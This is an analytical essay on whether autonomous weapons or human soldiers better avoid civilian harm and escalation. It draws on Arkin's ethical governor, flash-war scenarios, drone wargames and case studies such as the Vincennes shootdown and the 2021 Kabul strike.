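On 3 April 2003, Lieutenant Colonel Chris Hughes led soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division towards the Ali mosque in Najaf, one of the holiest sites in Shia Islam. The day before, 2,000 to 3,000 people had cheered his convoy after his talks with the city's leading Shia cleric, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported. Now agitators were spreading a false rumour that the Americans meant to seize the mosque and arrest the cleric. People filled the street and pressed forward. The website Banking on Baghdad describes a thin line of clerics, their arms barely linked, trying to calm the crowd.

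Hughes ordered, "Everybody smile!" He told his soldiers not to point their weapons, to go down on one knee and to relax. The crowd's mood eased and he withdrew his men. In CBS News' *A Calm Colonel's Strategic Victory*, he said a single shot in the air would have led to "some sort of massacre".

Warning shots were part of the army's escalation-of-force drill, so a weapon that followed the drill could have set off the violence it was meant to avoid. Hughes saw that people were afraid for the mosque, so he tried to look less like someone about to storm it. Lacey, who reported the order for *TIME*, thought the tactic helped win over an uncertain crowd.

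Only part of this required a person in the street. A remote commander could have ordered robots to lower their guns and leave, and they might have obeyed faster than nervous soldiers did. But Hughes had to recognise what the crowd feared, and the crowd had to believe that the soldiers meant the gesture. No one can say how much the smiles calmed the crowd, and how much the clerics or the withdrawal did.

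### How a flash war would unfold

The speed argument would apply even if machines became much better at reading a situation. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered, as automated trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow. Paul Scharre calls the military equivalent a "flash war". He and Horowitz warn that small missteps could escalate before anyone has time to intervene, even if every system works as intended.

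Here is an invented example. Countries A and B both patrol a disputed strait with armed drones that can return fire without approval.

1. One of A's drones turns its targeting radar on one of B's. A's commanders programmed this as a show of resolve.
2. B's software classifies the radar signal as preparation for an attack. It jams the radar and brings six more drones into range.
3. A's software has a rule that jamming plus approaching drones means an attack, so it fires and destroys two of them.
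4. B's drones fire back. B's shore battery automatically launches missiles at the ship that launched A's drones.
5. An officer on B's side sees the first alerts and orders the drones to pull back. A's software treats the gap as a tactical opportunity and attacks the battery.
6. About a minute after the radar came on, both leaders receive their first reports. A ship is burning, sailors are dead, and each government has data suggesting that the other side attacked first.

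Neither side's software has malfunctioned. A person at step 2 or 3 might have wondered why anyone would start a war with one drone, much as Petrov wondered why anyone would start one with five missiles. Even a person who made the wrong choice would have taken longer than the software, and that delay slows escalation, although nobody designed it to.

Engineers could also design a brake. If a person had to approve the missile launch at step 4, A and B might have lost only drones. But each side may fear losing to an enemy without that brake. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how his country would respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". In 2010 an automatic five-second pause in one important futures market helped to stop the stock market's fall. No authority can halt both sides in a war the way an exchange can halt trading for everybody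 at once.

The argument rests on this comparison and on imagined scenarios, not on recorded battles. It also requires governments to have delegated a good deal of authority already. In Laird's scenarios, machines speed up events, but frightened people still take the most dangerous step, the decision to escalate. He imagines NATO using swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences in Kaliningrad around 2030. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same networks, so Moscow might fear an attempt to disarm it and use nuclear weapons while it still could. Laird also thinks a government facing such fast weapons might strike first, before the weapons had done anything.

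### What the near misses can prove

Petrov and Arkhipov are famous because they held back and no war followed. An officer who believed a false alarm that his superiors then dismissed would be much less likely to become famous, and a nuclear war might have left few historians to record the mistake that caused it. So the famous cases show that people can calm a crisis, but not how often they do. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* quotes General George Butler, who took over US Strategic Air Command in 1991, as crediting the world's escape from nuclear war to "skill, luck and divine intervention", mostly the last. People also failed in September 1983, when the Soviet military shot down the stray airliner.

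A less famous false alarm, from June 1980, is in some ways better evidence because it wasn't chosen as an example of heroism. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs it from declassified documents. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, then 200 just 18 seconds later. The operators also had satellite and radar data, which showed no attack. Two minutes after the first warning, they sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

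NORAD, the command responsible for assessing attacks, declared an all-clear at 2:28, but a duty officer at the Pentagon later convened a conference call, then upgraded it to one for more senior officers. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes. The fault, which investigators traced to a 47-cent computer chip, came back three days later, and Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines.

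The reconstruction concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", because people follow their checklists. The criticism is fair, but starting an engine is reversible and nobody fired a missile. The wider record is also more reassuring. In 1979 and 1980, American command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year about possible missile launches. Fewer than 100 a year concerned anything that looked like a potential threat to North America, and none reached the highest level, which would have brought in the president. This sample is much larger than the few famous cases, and nobody chose it because it ended well. But it covers people and sensors working together, so it cannot show how much the people contributed.

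The same difficulty affects the Petrov case. Petrov's job was to check the satellite system that raised the false alarm, so his success shows at most that the system was safer with him than without him, not that people are safer than machines. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system falsely reports an attack once a year and that an officer believes one false report in ten. Together they will pass on a false alarm about once a decade. A second, independent detector that confirmed one false report in ten would do just as well.

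Machines have sometimes calmed a crisis too. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) describes how a Norwegian research rocket set off Russia's early-warning system in 1995, and how satellites then reassured Russia's leaders that no missiles were coming from the continental United States.

Doubt can also be dangerous, which the famous stories leave out. Petrov thought the odds were even, so he could just as easily have reported a malfunction during a real attack. His choice was defensible because wrongly confirming an attack could have been catastrophic, while his country could still have retaliated after a delay. A marine watching a car approach at 45 miles an hour may not be able to delay safely.

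Defenders of human control can accept all this, because they do not need to show that people usually get it right. If one mistake could kill millions, an officer who catches only a few false alarms is worth having, as long as he does not create new dangers. Savitsky's case shows that this cannot be assumed.

People also judge the same situation differently. Petrov believed that his colleagues, trained to obey orders, would have reported an attack, and in Ketov's version two officers looked at the same planes and reached opposite conclusions. A thousand copies of one program would make the same mistake in the same conditions. Engineers can reduce that risk by using different systems, as NORAD did in 1980 when it switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. This guards well against a faulty chip but less well against a mistaken assumption that all the designers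 share.

The 1980 reconstruction still argues that keeping humans in the loop is vital, but warns against expecting too much of them. People can add something only if they are free to disagree with the machine. The operators in June 1980 had no checklist option for saying they did not trust the display, and apparently none of them felt able to invent one.

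## The case that machines could do both more reliably

Ronald Arkin, the American roboticist whose "ethical governor" Sharkey criticised, thinks machines could spare more civilians than soldiers do. He argues that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, frustration or revenge, and that 150 years of humanitarian law have not stopped them. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls being human "the weakest point in the kill chain". He expects robots to do better than soldiers eventually, though never perfectly. He describes his own research, which the US Army helped to fund, as "baby-steps".

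### Six advantages over a soldier

Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons why robots could come to obey the law of war better than people do. The most important is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who waits to be sure may die, whereas a commander can sacrifice a robot. If the marines at Ramadi had parked an armed robot 150 metres up the road, it could have let the Opel drive up to it. A bomber would have destroyed only a machine, and since the driver was not a bomber, the family would have lived.

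A robot can safely hold fire only if nobody is near it. If it had stood beside the marines, holding fire would have put them in danger, and Arkin wants robots to work alongside soldiers. Soldiers can keep their distance from the robot at a checkpoint, but not in a house where a squad is coming through the door behind it. A remotely controlled robot would have the same advantage, since its operator is somewhere safe. Arkin cites abuses involving Predator and Reaper drones under direct human control, which he takes as further proof of human failings, but they also suggest that physical safety alone does not make people careful about whom they shoot.

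Engineers can also build machines without fear or anger. But emotions help people understand each other, as Human Rights Watch argues, and sometimes stop them from killing. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War. Only 15% had fired at the enemy during an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. He uses the figure, which historians have since disputed, to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters, but it could equally show a reluctance to kill that no robot would share. Several of the motives he lists for killing civilians, such as punishing a population or removing an ethnic group, are policies that leaders can choose calmly. An army of robots might carry them out with nobody in the ranks to refuse, so Arkin proposes building robots that can refuse.

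People under stress also tend to fit new information to what they already believe, which Arkin calls "scenario fulfillment". He suggests that this contributed to the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Software need not do this, but a designer's mistaken assumption can have a similar effect, as when the Soviet warning system mistook sunlight for missiles. The best reply is that once engineers find such a mistake, they can correct it in every copy of the program, while an army has to retrain its soldiers one at a time.

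Robots could also carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that works through walls, and could combine readings from many sources much faster than a person. But the sensors would not show intent, and a soldier could look at the same readings on a screen. Speed does help if the machine uses the time it saves to check again.

Finally, a robot working with soldiers could record and report their crimes, and soldiers who knew this might behave better. That would be valuable, but an unarmed robot with a camera could do the same.

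Arkin (2015), in *Counterpoint*, makes a narrower claim than his critics sometimes suggest. He relies on what he calls "bounded morality", meaning that a machine has to behave well only in the situations its designers built it for. He suggests using robots to guard perimeters, counter snipers and clear rooms, though the last is surprising because civilians may be inside. He also prefers wars between states to counterinsurgencies, because robots would meet fewer civilians. Ramadi was a counterinsurgency, so Ramos could be right about close combat among civilians even if Arkin is right about a guarded border.

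### How the ethical governor works

The governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. It is named after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits. Arkin's group gave it two kinds of constraint. Prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, come from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. Obligations, such as an instruction to attack enemy convoys inside a certain zone, come from the rules of engagement. When the robot proposes an attack, the software runs four checks.

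1. **Is the target clear enough?** The robot's perception software labels each object, for example as a combatant, and attaches a level of certainty. People set a minimum level before the mission. Below it, the robot holds fire and may move to get a better view.
2. **Does any prohibition apply?** One is enough to veto the attack.
3. **Does any obligation apply?** If not, the robot holds fire even though the target is lawful.
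4. **Can it limit the damage?** The software searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to others. If the harm would still be too great for a target of that importance, the robot holds fire.

Arkin's group tested the design in simulation. In one scenario, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy troops at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The designers had decided beforehand how much harm to accept, using invented figures for the weapons and the target's importance.

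In both scenarios, the governor's input identified the troops and vehicles as the enemy's. The simulations therefore do not refute Sharkey's objection that the design depends on some other component to identify targets. Arkin himself lists distinguishing combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain.

The first check is meant to deal with this by holding fire when the software is unsure, but it depends on accurate estimates of certainty. If the software assigns 95% certainty to judgements that are right only 70% of the time, a 90% minimum would let all of them through.

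Someone also has to choose the minimum level of certainty, since the law gives no figure and the governor cannot work without one. Defenders could reasonably count this as an advantage, because lawyers can inspect a number and argue about it, whereas nobody knows how certain a frightened marine must be before he fires.

The governor also offers only limited protection against bad orders. The design requires "two-key" permission to change the rules that encode the law of war. This could stop one rogue officer, but not a government that wants to remove the rules.

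Arkin's ethical governor is a better argument for adding machine checks than for removing human ones, because an army could put the same veto on a weapon that a soldier controls. Arkin himself would welcome software that advises human fighters on ethics. A soldier whose weapon had this veto might well do better than either an unaided soldier or an autonomous weapon.

*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls parts of Arkin's 2009 architecture dated but endorses his view of how unreliable human soldiers are. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use the architecture.

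### The threshold and the duty

Arkin (2020) says in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* that armies should accept autonomous weapons only if they outperform soldiers "with respect to noncombatant casualties". He supports a moratorium until someone has shown this, and a ban if the technology cannot reduce such casualties.

A robot that never fired would pass a test based on casualties alone. Arkin avoided this problem in his earlier essay by asking for better compliance with the law without any loss in mission performance. But the law allows some attacks that kill civilians, so a robot could break it less often than soldiers do and still kill more people by making more lawful attacks. A fair test would have to count both violations and casualties, on the same mission and against the same enemy.

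If robots proved better than soldiers at sparing civilians, Arkin thinks armies might be morally required to use them. He compares this with Human Rights Watch's position on precision-guided weapons in cities. An army that drops an unguided bomb on a crowded district when it has a guided one is taking lives it could have spared, and he thinks the same could one day be true of an army that sends soldiers when it has better robots.

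Arkin's argument may also support building robots that do not kill, a conclusion he does not want. If a robot can risk destruction to spare a civilian, it could also risk destruction to capture an enemy soldier alive. Arkin could reply that capture is often impossible, for instance from the air, and that lawyers dispute whether attackers have any duty to attempt it. That reply is much weaker for a robot clearing a room, and anyone who holds the claim in principle will reject the duty anyway.

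### Comparing a robot with a bomb

Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks critics have misunderstood what the law requires. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, he argues that the rule of distinction binds the people who attack, not their equipment. A rifle or a bomb cannot tell a soldier from a cleaner, yet people can use both lawfully. It would be strange to forbid a weapon that can partly tell them apart because it sometimes makes mistakes.

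Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with between five and ten civilians inside and an office building next door. The target is important enough that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker could drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or send in a small autonomous drone with a gun. The drone recognises uniforms well but weapons less well. It would probably kill three to five civilians, because it might mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I tells attackers to choose means that minimise harm to civilians, so Wood concludes that the attacker would be legally required to use the drone.

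One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner because she is near a target, while the drone makes her the target. Wood replies that the attacker is aiming at the command centre in both cases. The drone is not an agent and makes no choices but carries out a process that people started, so in his view it cannot "attack" anyone in the legal sense.

Wood's reply is persuasive when the target is a single building that the attacker already knows to be a military objective, but less so when the attacker sends the same drone into a neighbourhood to look for people with rifles. The attacker then has no command centre to aim at, and the drone's mistake about the mop determines whom the attack is directed against. The comparison with a bomb also sets a low standard. The alternative at Ramadi was a marine who could wave, and an autonomous weapon there would have to do better than him. Wood accepts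 that using some of these weapons in some places would be unlawful, but denies that this is a reason to reject them all.

Wood answers the worry about surrender by noting that the treaty protects people who "clearly" express an intention to surrender. Attackers do not have to guess at hidden intentions, and he says some existing systems can already recognise raised hands and discarded weapons. For the wounded, the legal test is what an attacker should have recognised from the information reasonably available. A pilot firing on a trench cannot see what an infantryman inside it can, so he is legally required to recognise less, and Wood would apply the same reasoning to an autonomous aircraft. This seems to reward armies for using weapons that gather less information. The duty to choose the least harmful weapon limits the problem, but only when the army has a better one.

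Wood admits that in wars without uniforms, machines will be practically unable to tell fighters from civilians while nobody is fighting, but he thinks people will be too. A cautious program would therefore treat everyone as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence that they were taking part in hostilities, such as a rifle pointed at soldiers. It would spare many lookouts, supply carriers and people who phone in mortar targets.

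Together with Arkin's point about self-preservation, this gives the best answer to the example of the child crouched by the road. The robot can hold fire and let the patrol stop without understanding what the child is doing. But it would also spare some people who were planting bombs, and those bombs might kill soldiers later. A commander who has lost soldiers that way may ask for a less cautious program.

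### The Commission's judgement

The US National Security Commission on AI reached a similar view in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report. It judged that more accurate target recognition could save civilians by reducing misidentification, provided that a human authorises the weapon's use and the makers design and test it properly. It also warned that if armies required a person to approve every step of an attack, commanders might turn to less precise, unguided weapons.

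The Commission cites a study of American operations in Afghanistan to support its judgement about misidentification. The study is about mistakes that people made, so it shows a problem for AI to solve but is not evidence that AI can solve it.

The same chapter warns that AI will probably speed up war and leave less time for de-escalation. It adds that competition could push countries to field untested systems, or to favour designs that react faster and leave people less time for oversight. This is a problem for Arkin's argument, which depends on the machine using its speed for checking. Even if a weapon became better at recognising civilians, it could still make a fight harder to stop.

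### When nobody is on board

The case for machines in de-escalation rests mostly on the idea that a country retaliates less when it loses a machine than when it loses people. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, calls the explanation "remote-controlled restraint". When a country loses only a machine, its leaders have less reason to weaken the enemy in return or prove their resolve, and they are less angry, so they are less inclined to take risks for revenge.

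The two Turkish incidents differed in other ways, and the second came after the first had strained relations. So Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, designed wargames that varied only whether an aircraft had people on board. He asked national security professionals to plan a response to a crisis in which an enemy shoots down an American military aircraft. He randomly assigned groups to learn either that the aircraft was a drone or that it had people on board. He repeated the games with different players and checked the findings with a survey experiment on military officers.

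The results supported his theory. He reported in War on the Rocks that using drones can lead to less escalation than using crewed aircraft. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the difference to the absence of a crew. But the players had not lost colleagues and did not answer to angry voters, so the games are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a real crisis.

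On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that Lin-Greenberg prices at $130 million. President Trump said "We had nobody in the drone" and added that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) concludes that, because the aircraft was a drone, the incident did not start a wider war.

That is plausible, but the crisis came closer to bloodshed than this account suggests. Trump said he called off strikes on Iran ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him that about 150 people would die. He thought this was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. He had a reason to hold back because no one was aboard the drone, but he still had to ask how many people the strikes would kill.

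The main objection is that leaders use drones in situations where they would not risk a pilot, which can produce more confrontations. Lin-Greenberg raises this "moral hazard" himself in his 2025 book, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. Suppose, for illustration, that crewed flights along a border led to two shootdowns a decade, each with a 10% chance of starting a wider conflict. If drones reduced that chance to 4% but led to ten shootdowns, the expected number of wider conflicts would double, from 0.2 to 0.4 a decade. Lin-Greenberg replies that many countries now use drones without the escalation people predicted, though he does not claim that drones prevent war.

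### From remote control to autonomy

The Global Hawk and the drones in the wargames were remotely piloted. Lin-Greenberg treats the effect of greater autonomy as an open question, asking in MIT News, "What does it look like when more drones are more autonomous?"

His argument about losses should also apply to autonomous aircraft. They have no crew either, so their owners have equally little reason to avenge them. A government might even gain a new way to back down, by blaming an incident on faulty software. But its enemy would have to believe the excuse, which a government could also use to cover a deliberate attack.

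The decision to hold back does not carry over to autonomous weapons. People made that decision in the wargames and in 2019, after learning that nobody had died. If both sides' aircraft can return fire without approval, as in the example of the disputed strait, several exchanges may be over before any leader learns this. The wargames also tested how people respond to losing a drone, not to being attacked by one, and an autonomous weapon that kills a ship's crew gives the other side all the usual reasons for revenge.

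Programmers could write some of this restraint into the weapons. A government could bar its aircraft from firing solely in response to the loss of another machine, copying Russia's restraint in October 2015. The Commission similarly suggested that the United States, Russia and China agree on "automated escalation tripwires" to stop machines from escalating in certain situations unless a human intervenes. But an enemy who learned of such a rule could shoot down drones without fear of retaliation, and the government might then abandon the rule.

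At a checkpoint, a remotely controlled robot could wait as long before firing as an autonomous one. Autonomy is most useful when jamming has cut the link or events move too fast for a distant operator to respond, but in those situations nobody could call the robot off.

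## How often people misidentify civilians

Arkin's test is whether autonomous weapons spare more civilians than soldiers do, so applying it requires an error rate for soldiers. Armed forces count some of the civilians they harm, but those counts are hard to turn into an error rate.

American soldiers in Iraq killed 681 civilians and 120 insurgents in escalation-of-force incidents, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count, so about 85% of the dead were civilians. That percentage can't be read as an error rate, because the count leaves out the drivers who stopped at a checkpoint and then went on their way, as most did. If soldiers had dealt with a million cars, for example, the 681 civilian deaths would come to fewer than one for every thousand cars.

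Both figures could be right, because the 85% measures how reliable a soldier's decision to shoot was, while the other measures how dangerous a checkpoint was for an ordinary driver. Neither includes the bombers whom soldiers waved through. Comparing a machine's figure of one kind with a human figure of the other can make either the machine or the human look better.

### Half the incidents in Afghanistan

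The best-known figure comes from CNA, an American research organisation that analysed civilian casualties for the US military during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) reports that in about half the incidents in Afghanistan, American forces had mistaken the civilians they attacked for the enemy. The forces had assumed that civilians died because they were near a genuine target. More precise bombs do not prevent deaths from misidentification, because the civilian is the intended target.

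Soldiers make these mistakes in two ways: they either misread how someone looks or behaves, as the marines at Ramadi did, or attach correct information to the wrong person, as when a drone crew tracking a fighter's car loses it in traffic and follows somebody else's.

"Half" is a share of incidents, not of deaths, and one air strike can kill dozens of people. It also covers only incidents that went wrong, so it can rise without soldiers misidentifying civilians more often. Suppose an army has ten incidents of misidentification and ten of collateral damage in a year. If the number of collateral damage incidents then halves, misidentification rises from 50% of incidents to 67%.

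In *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis report written for the US Joint Staff, Lewis had already called misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. He found that it often happened when troops fired in self-defence at people who seemed to have hostile intent. In one type of case, aircraft attacked people digging beside a road that soldiers used, and the digging turned out to be harmless.

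Lewis and Ilachinski also describe an attack helicopter crew who saw two figures digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so they moved to look from another angle and saw that the figures were children. This is close to Ramos's hard case, and the crew identified the civilians correctly. But a casualty database would not include the incident because no civilian was hurt, so we cannot use such a database alone to work out how often people identify civilians correctly.

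Records of these failures are also incomplete. Reliable numbers for Afghanistan begin only in 2009, the eighth year of the war. The Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), an earlier study with almost the same title, counts local noncombatants whom coalition forces killed or wounded. It describes the available data as "ranging from robust to mixed quality to nonexistent". CNA's analysts have since examined about 2,000 incidents, including some from Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. The figure of one half applies to Afghanistan, but quoting it alongside the larger total can easily suggest that it covers all five countries.

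Not everyone in the Pentagon accepted that misidentification was a major problem. A Joint Staff review of operations between 2015 and 2017 found that the process for identifying targets had enough guidance and did not add to the risk. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon review of civilian casualties resulting from United States operations* reports that two members of the study group dissented, arguing that a study based on interviews was unlikely to detect such errors because the people who make them generally do not know. Their objection seems strong, since a pilot who still believes that he hit a fighter will report a success.

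### Strikes, reports and admissions

Unlike the Afghan figure, the data on the air war against Islamic State include a count of all the strikes. The US-led coalition carried out 28,783 between August 2014 and December 2017, according to CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. The coalition received 1,820 reports of possible civilian casualties and judged 220 of them credible. That is one credible report for every 131 strikes, or one report of any kind for every 16.

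The lower rate is too low because the coalition accepted a report only if a strike had more likely than not caused casualties, and CENTCOM concedes that rejections often reflect a lack of evidence. Airwars, a monitoring group, has tracked at least 8,198 civilian deaths from coalition actions, while the coalition admits 1,437 casualties. The true rate could exceed even the higher rate, because some deaths may never have been reported to the coalition. These figures also don't separate misidentification from collateral damage. A researcher could try to separate them using the more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments that The New York Times obtained for *The Civilian Casualty Files*, but only for reported incidents.

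The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, counts only casualties from weapons that Americans operated. If an allied army bombs the wrong house on American advice, the American total does not include the people killed.

### What troops said in 2006

Arkin's evidence about soldiers includes MHAT IV, an anonymous US Army survey named after the mental health team that ran it. Between late August and early October 2006, the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. About 10% admitted abusing noncombatants or damaging their property, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. Soldiers who screened positive for a mental health problem were twice as likely to have hit or kicked a noncombatant. Arkin also cites the 17% who agreed that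 all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.

In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official praises the troops' leaders, saying that soldiers who had such thoughts did not act on them, but the 10% were describing things they had done.

Even so, the survey is weak evidence about misidentification, because a soldier may abuse a man he has correctly identified as a civilian, and one who respects Iraqis may still mistake a farmer's spade for a rifle. The survey did not test whether soldiers could tell civilians from combatants, and it cannot show how many of the 17% acted on that opinion. It supports Arkin's narrower point that some soldiers under strain abuse people, which a robot without anger would have no motive to do. But armies could try a cheaper remedy first. The survey team thought that shorter deployments or longer breaks between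 them would help, the Sun Journal reported.

### Shooting in the laboratory

Experiments can fill gaps in war records because the experimenter knows who was armed and counts every decision, including the correct ones. In a 2012 experiment by the Dutch psychologist Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues, 36 police officers faced suspects on video who either surrendered or drew a gun and fired. When a device fired small plastic bullets back at the officers, they were more inclined to shoot, and they hit more of the suspects who were surrendering.

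This is the most direct evidence for Arkin's claim about self-preservation, since the same people made more of these mistakes when they could get hurt. But fear may not be the only cause. Adam Biggs, Matthew Cain and Stephen Mitroff found in 2015 that people who shot civilians in a simulator had trouble stopping an action they had already started, but were not especially impulsive. Training in how to stop reduced the number of civilians they shot.

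The error rates from such experiments do not apply directly to a battlefield. The designers can raise or lower them by changing how many suspects have guns, how clearly the guns show or how long participants have to respond. The task is also simpler than the legal one, because participants have to see a weapon, whereas a soldier may have to decide whether an unarmed man is directing mortar fire. An army could still test humans and machines in the same simulator, and a difference between their scores would be more informative than either score alone.

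### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civil and military planes. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down. It was Iran Air flight 655, and all 290 people aboard died.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with recordings from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but men in the control room had reported it descending towards the ship, as an attacker might. Fogarty attributed this to stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of the data, which is the "scenario fulfillment" that Arkin cites.

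So people misjudged an aircraft that the sensors had tracked correctly. Software that compared successive altitudes would have kept reporting a climb however loud the battle became. This is as clear a case as any on record of an error that a machine would have avoided.

Other failures that day were less simple. An operator linked the aircraft to a military code, probably one from another plane still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Automatic matching might have prevented this mistake or made it faster. The large displays in the control room did not show altitude, a design fault that forced officers to find it on small readouts. The aircraft also had not answered the ship's radio warnings. If the designers of an automatic system had treated silence, a course towards the ship and take-off from a shared airport as enough to justify firing, the system could have shot down a climbing airliner without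 misreading any data.

The captain of the frigate *Sides*, which was nearby and under similar pressure, judged that the same aircraft was no threat. A human baseline drawn from one ship would therefore be misleading, because a machine that outperformed the crew that saw a threat might only have equalled the crew of the *Sides*.

### Eight hours over Kabul

An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, including seven children. The people who planned it were in no danger themselves, but they feared for others. Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 American service members, and intelligence had warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. The team followed an aid worker driving such a car for about eight hours, mistook the water containers in it for explosives, and fired when he reached a courtyard.

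Mahshie (2021), in *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, reported that the Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law but blamed mistakes in execution, poor communication and "confirmation bias". Once the team suspected the car, each ordinary stop looked like part of a plot, so watching for longer gave them more footage to misread. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, noted that Said also found that a lack of high-resolution video had contributed.

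A child was visible in the footage about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought people would see the child only if they were looking. Software is good at this kind of search, and Lewis and Ilachinski suggest that an alert about people entering the area, perhaps with an automatic pause, might have given the team time to look again. Such an alert would do more to prevent the collateral damage than to correct the original mistake about the driver.

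They attribute the mistake to a gap in procedure. The car had reportedly stopped at the offices of a humanitarian organisation. American analysts routinely checked whether a suspect had visited places linked to the enemy, but they had no matching process for places that suggested innocence. A computer could run both checks, but it would not add the second by itself. An autonomous weapon programmed only to find a white Corolla carrying suspicious containers would have had the same bad information as the team, and there would have been fewer chances to question it.

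Haste can also distort judgement, even when the people making it are safe. A U.S. military inquiry into a strike near El Buur, Somalia, on 1 April 2018 found that video analysts had felt under pressure to report quickly. Later reviewers had time to replay the tape methodically, which the inquiry considered the biggest reason their assessment differed. A machine might do well here because it can replay footage in seconds, but only if it can recognise what the footage shows.

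Supporters of human control often point out that it allows a person to be held accountable for a mistake, but it does not ensure that anyone will be. After the Kabul strike, the military held no one accountable, as the PBS NewsHour's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes* discussed.

### A launcher facing the wrong way

On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran was expecting retaliation. It shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 a few minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people aboard.

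Iran's civil aviation investigators said that the unit had moved and had not properly realigned its launcher with north. The error was more than 100 degrees, so an airliner leaving Tehran appeared to be approaching it. The operator reported a target, but his message did not reach the command centre, and he fired without the required approval. Canada's investigators accepted that the attack was not premeditated, but complained that Iran had given too little evidence for its account. Iran was investigating deaths it had caused, as the United States had in 1988.

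If the account is right, stress may explain why the operator fired, but it doesn't explain why his screen showed the target in the wrong place. An autonomous launcher with the same alignment would have registered the same false approach. It could have avoided the disaster by checking the target against the airliner's transponder and the airport's departures, or a lock could have prevented it from firing without approval. An army could fit the same lock to a launcher with a human operator. The authorities could also have prevented the deaths without new technology by closing the airspace to airliners that night.

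### What a machine would have to beat

The coalition's figures show that at least one air strike in 131 led to a credible report of civilian casualties. The Afghan studies suggest that misidentification causes a large share of such harm, but multiplying that share by the strike figure would mix different wars, weapons and counting rules. Checkpoint logs record who died far better than who approached. With these numbers, someone could recognise a machine that is very bad at identifying civilians, but not one that is slightly better than people.

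The rate of human error also changes with procedures. Checkpoint and convoy shootings in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005, the period that includes the deaths at Ramadi. Lewis and Ilachinski report a significant drop after American forces changed their procedures that summer. In Afghanistan, new guidance and other changes reduced civilian harm by 20% within a year. Some faults were very easy to correct. For example, soldiers had been warning drivers with green lasers, which some drivers took as a signal to go. But when forces stopped firing warning shots because a few had hurt civilians, total casualties rose, since soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn people.

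A robot that outperformed the soldiers of early 2005 might therefore do worse than soldiers with rumble strips, clear signs and a different laser. A fair test would compare the robot with the best combination of people and equipment that the same army could realistically provide, including people who use software to check their judgement.

Several kinds of engagement appear to have no usable baseline for human error. When soldiers clear a house, records may list who died but not how many people the soldiers saw and correctly spared. Records are similarly incomplete when soldiers must judge whether someone is surrendering or wounded, since an error can leave no witness on the other side. The American studies also provide little evidence of how often Russian or Ukrainian troops misidentify people, or how Americans would do against a large uniformed army. Mistaken attacks on airliners are so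 rare that a machine could go decades without one and still be no safer than a human crew.

Better records could fill some of these gaps, but the United States has been cutting back its efforts to keep them. The DoW Inspector General (2026) found that Pentagon bodies had stopped funding the civilian harm data platform and had lost or reassigned many of the staff who worked on the problem.

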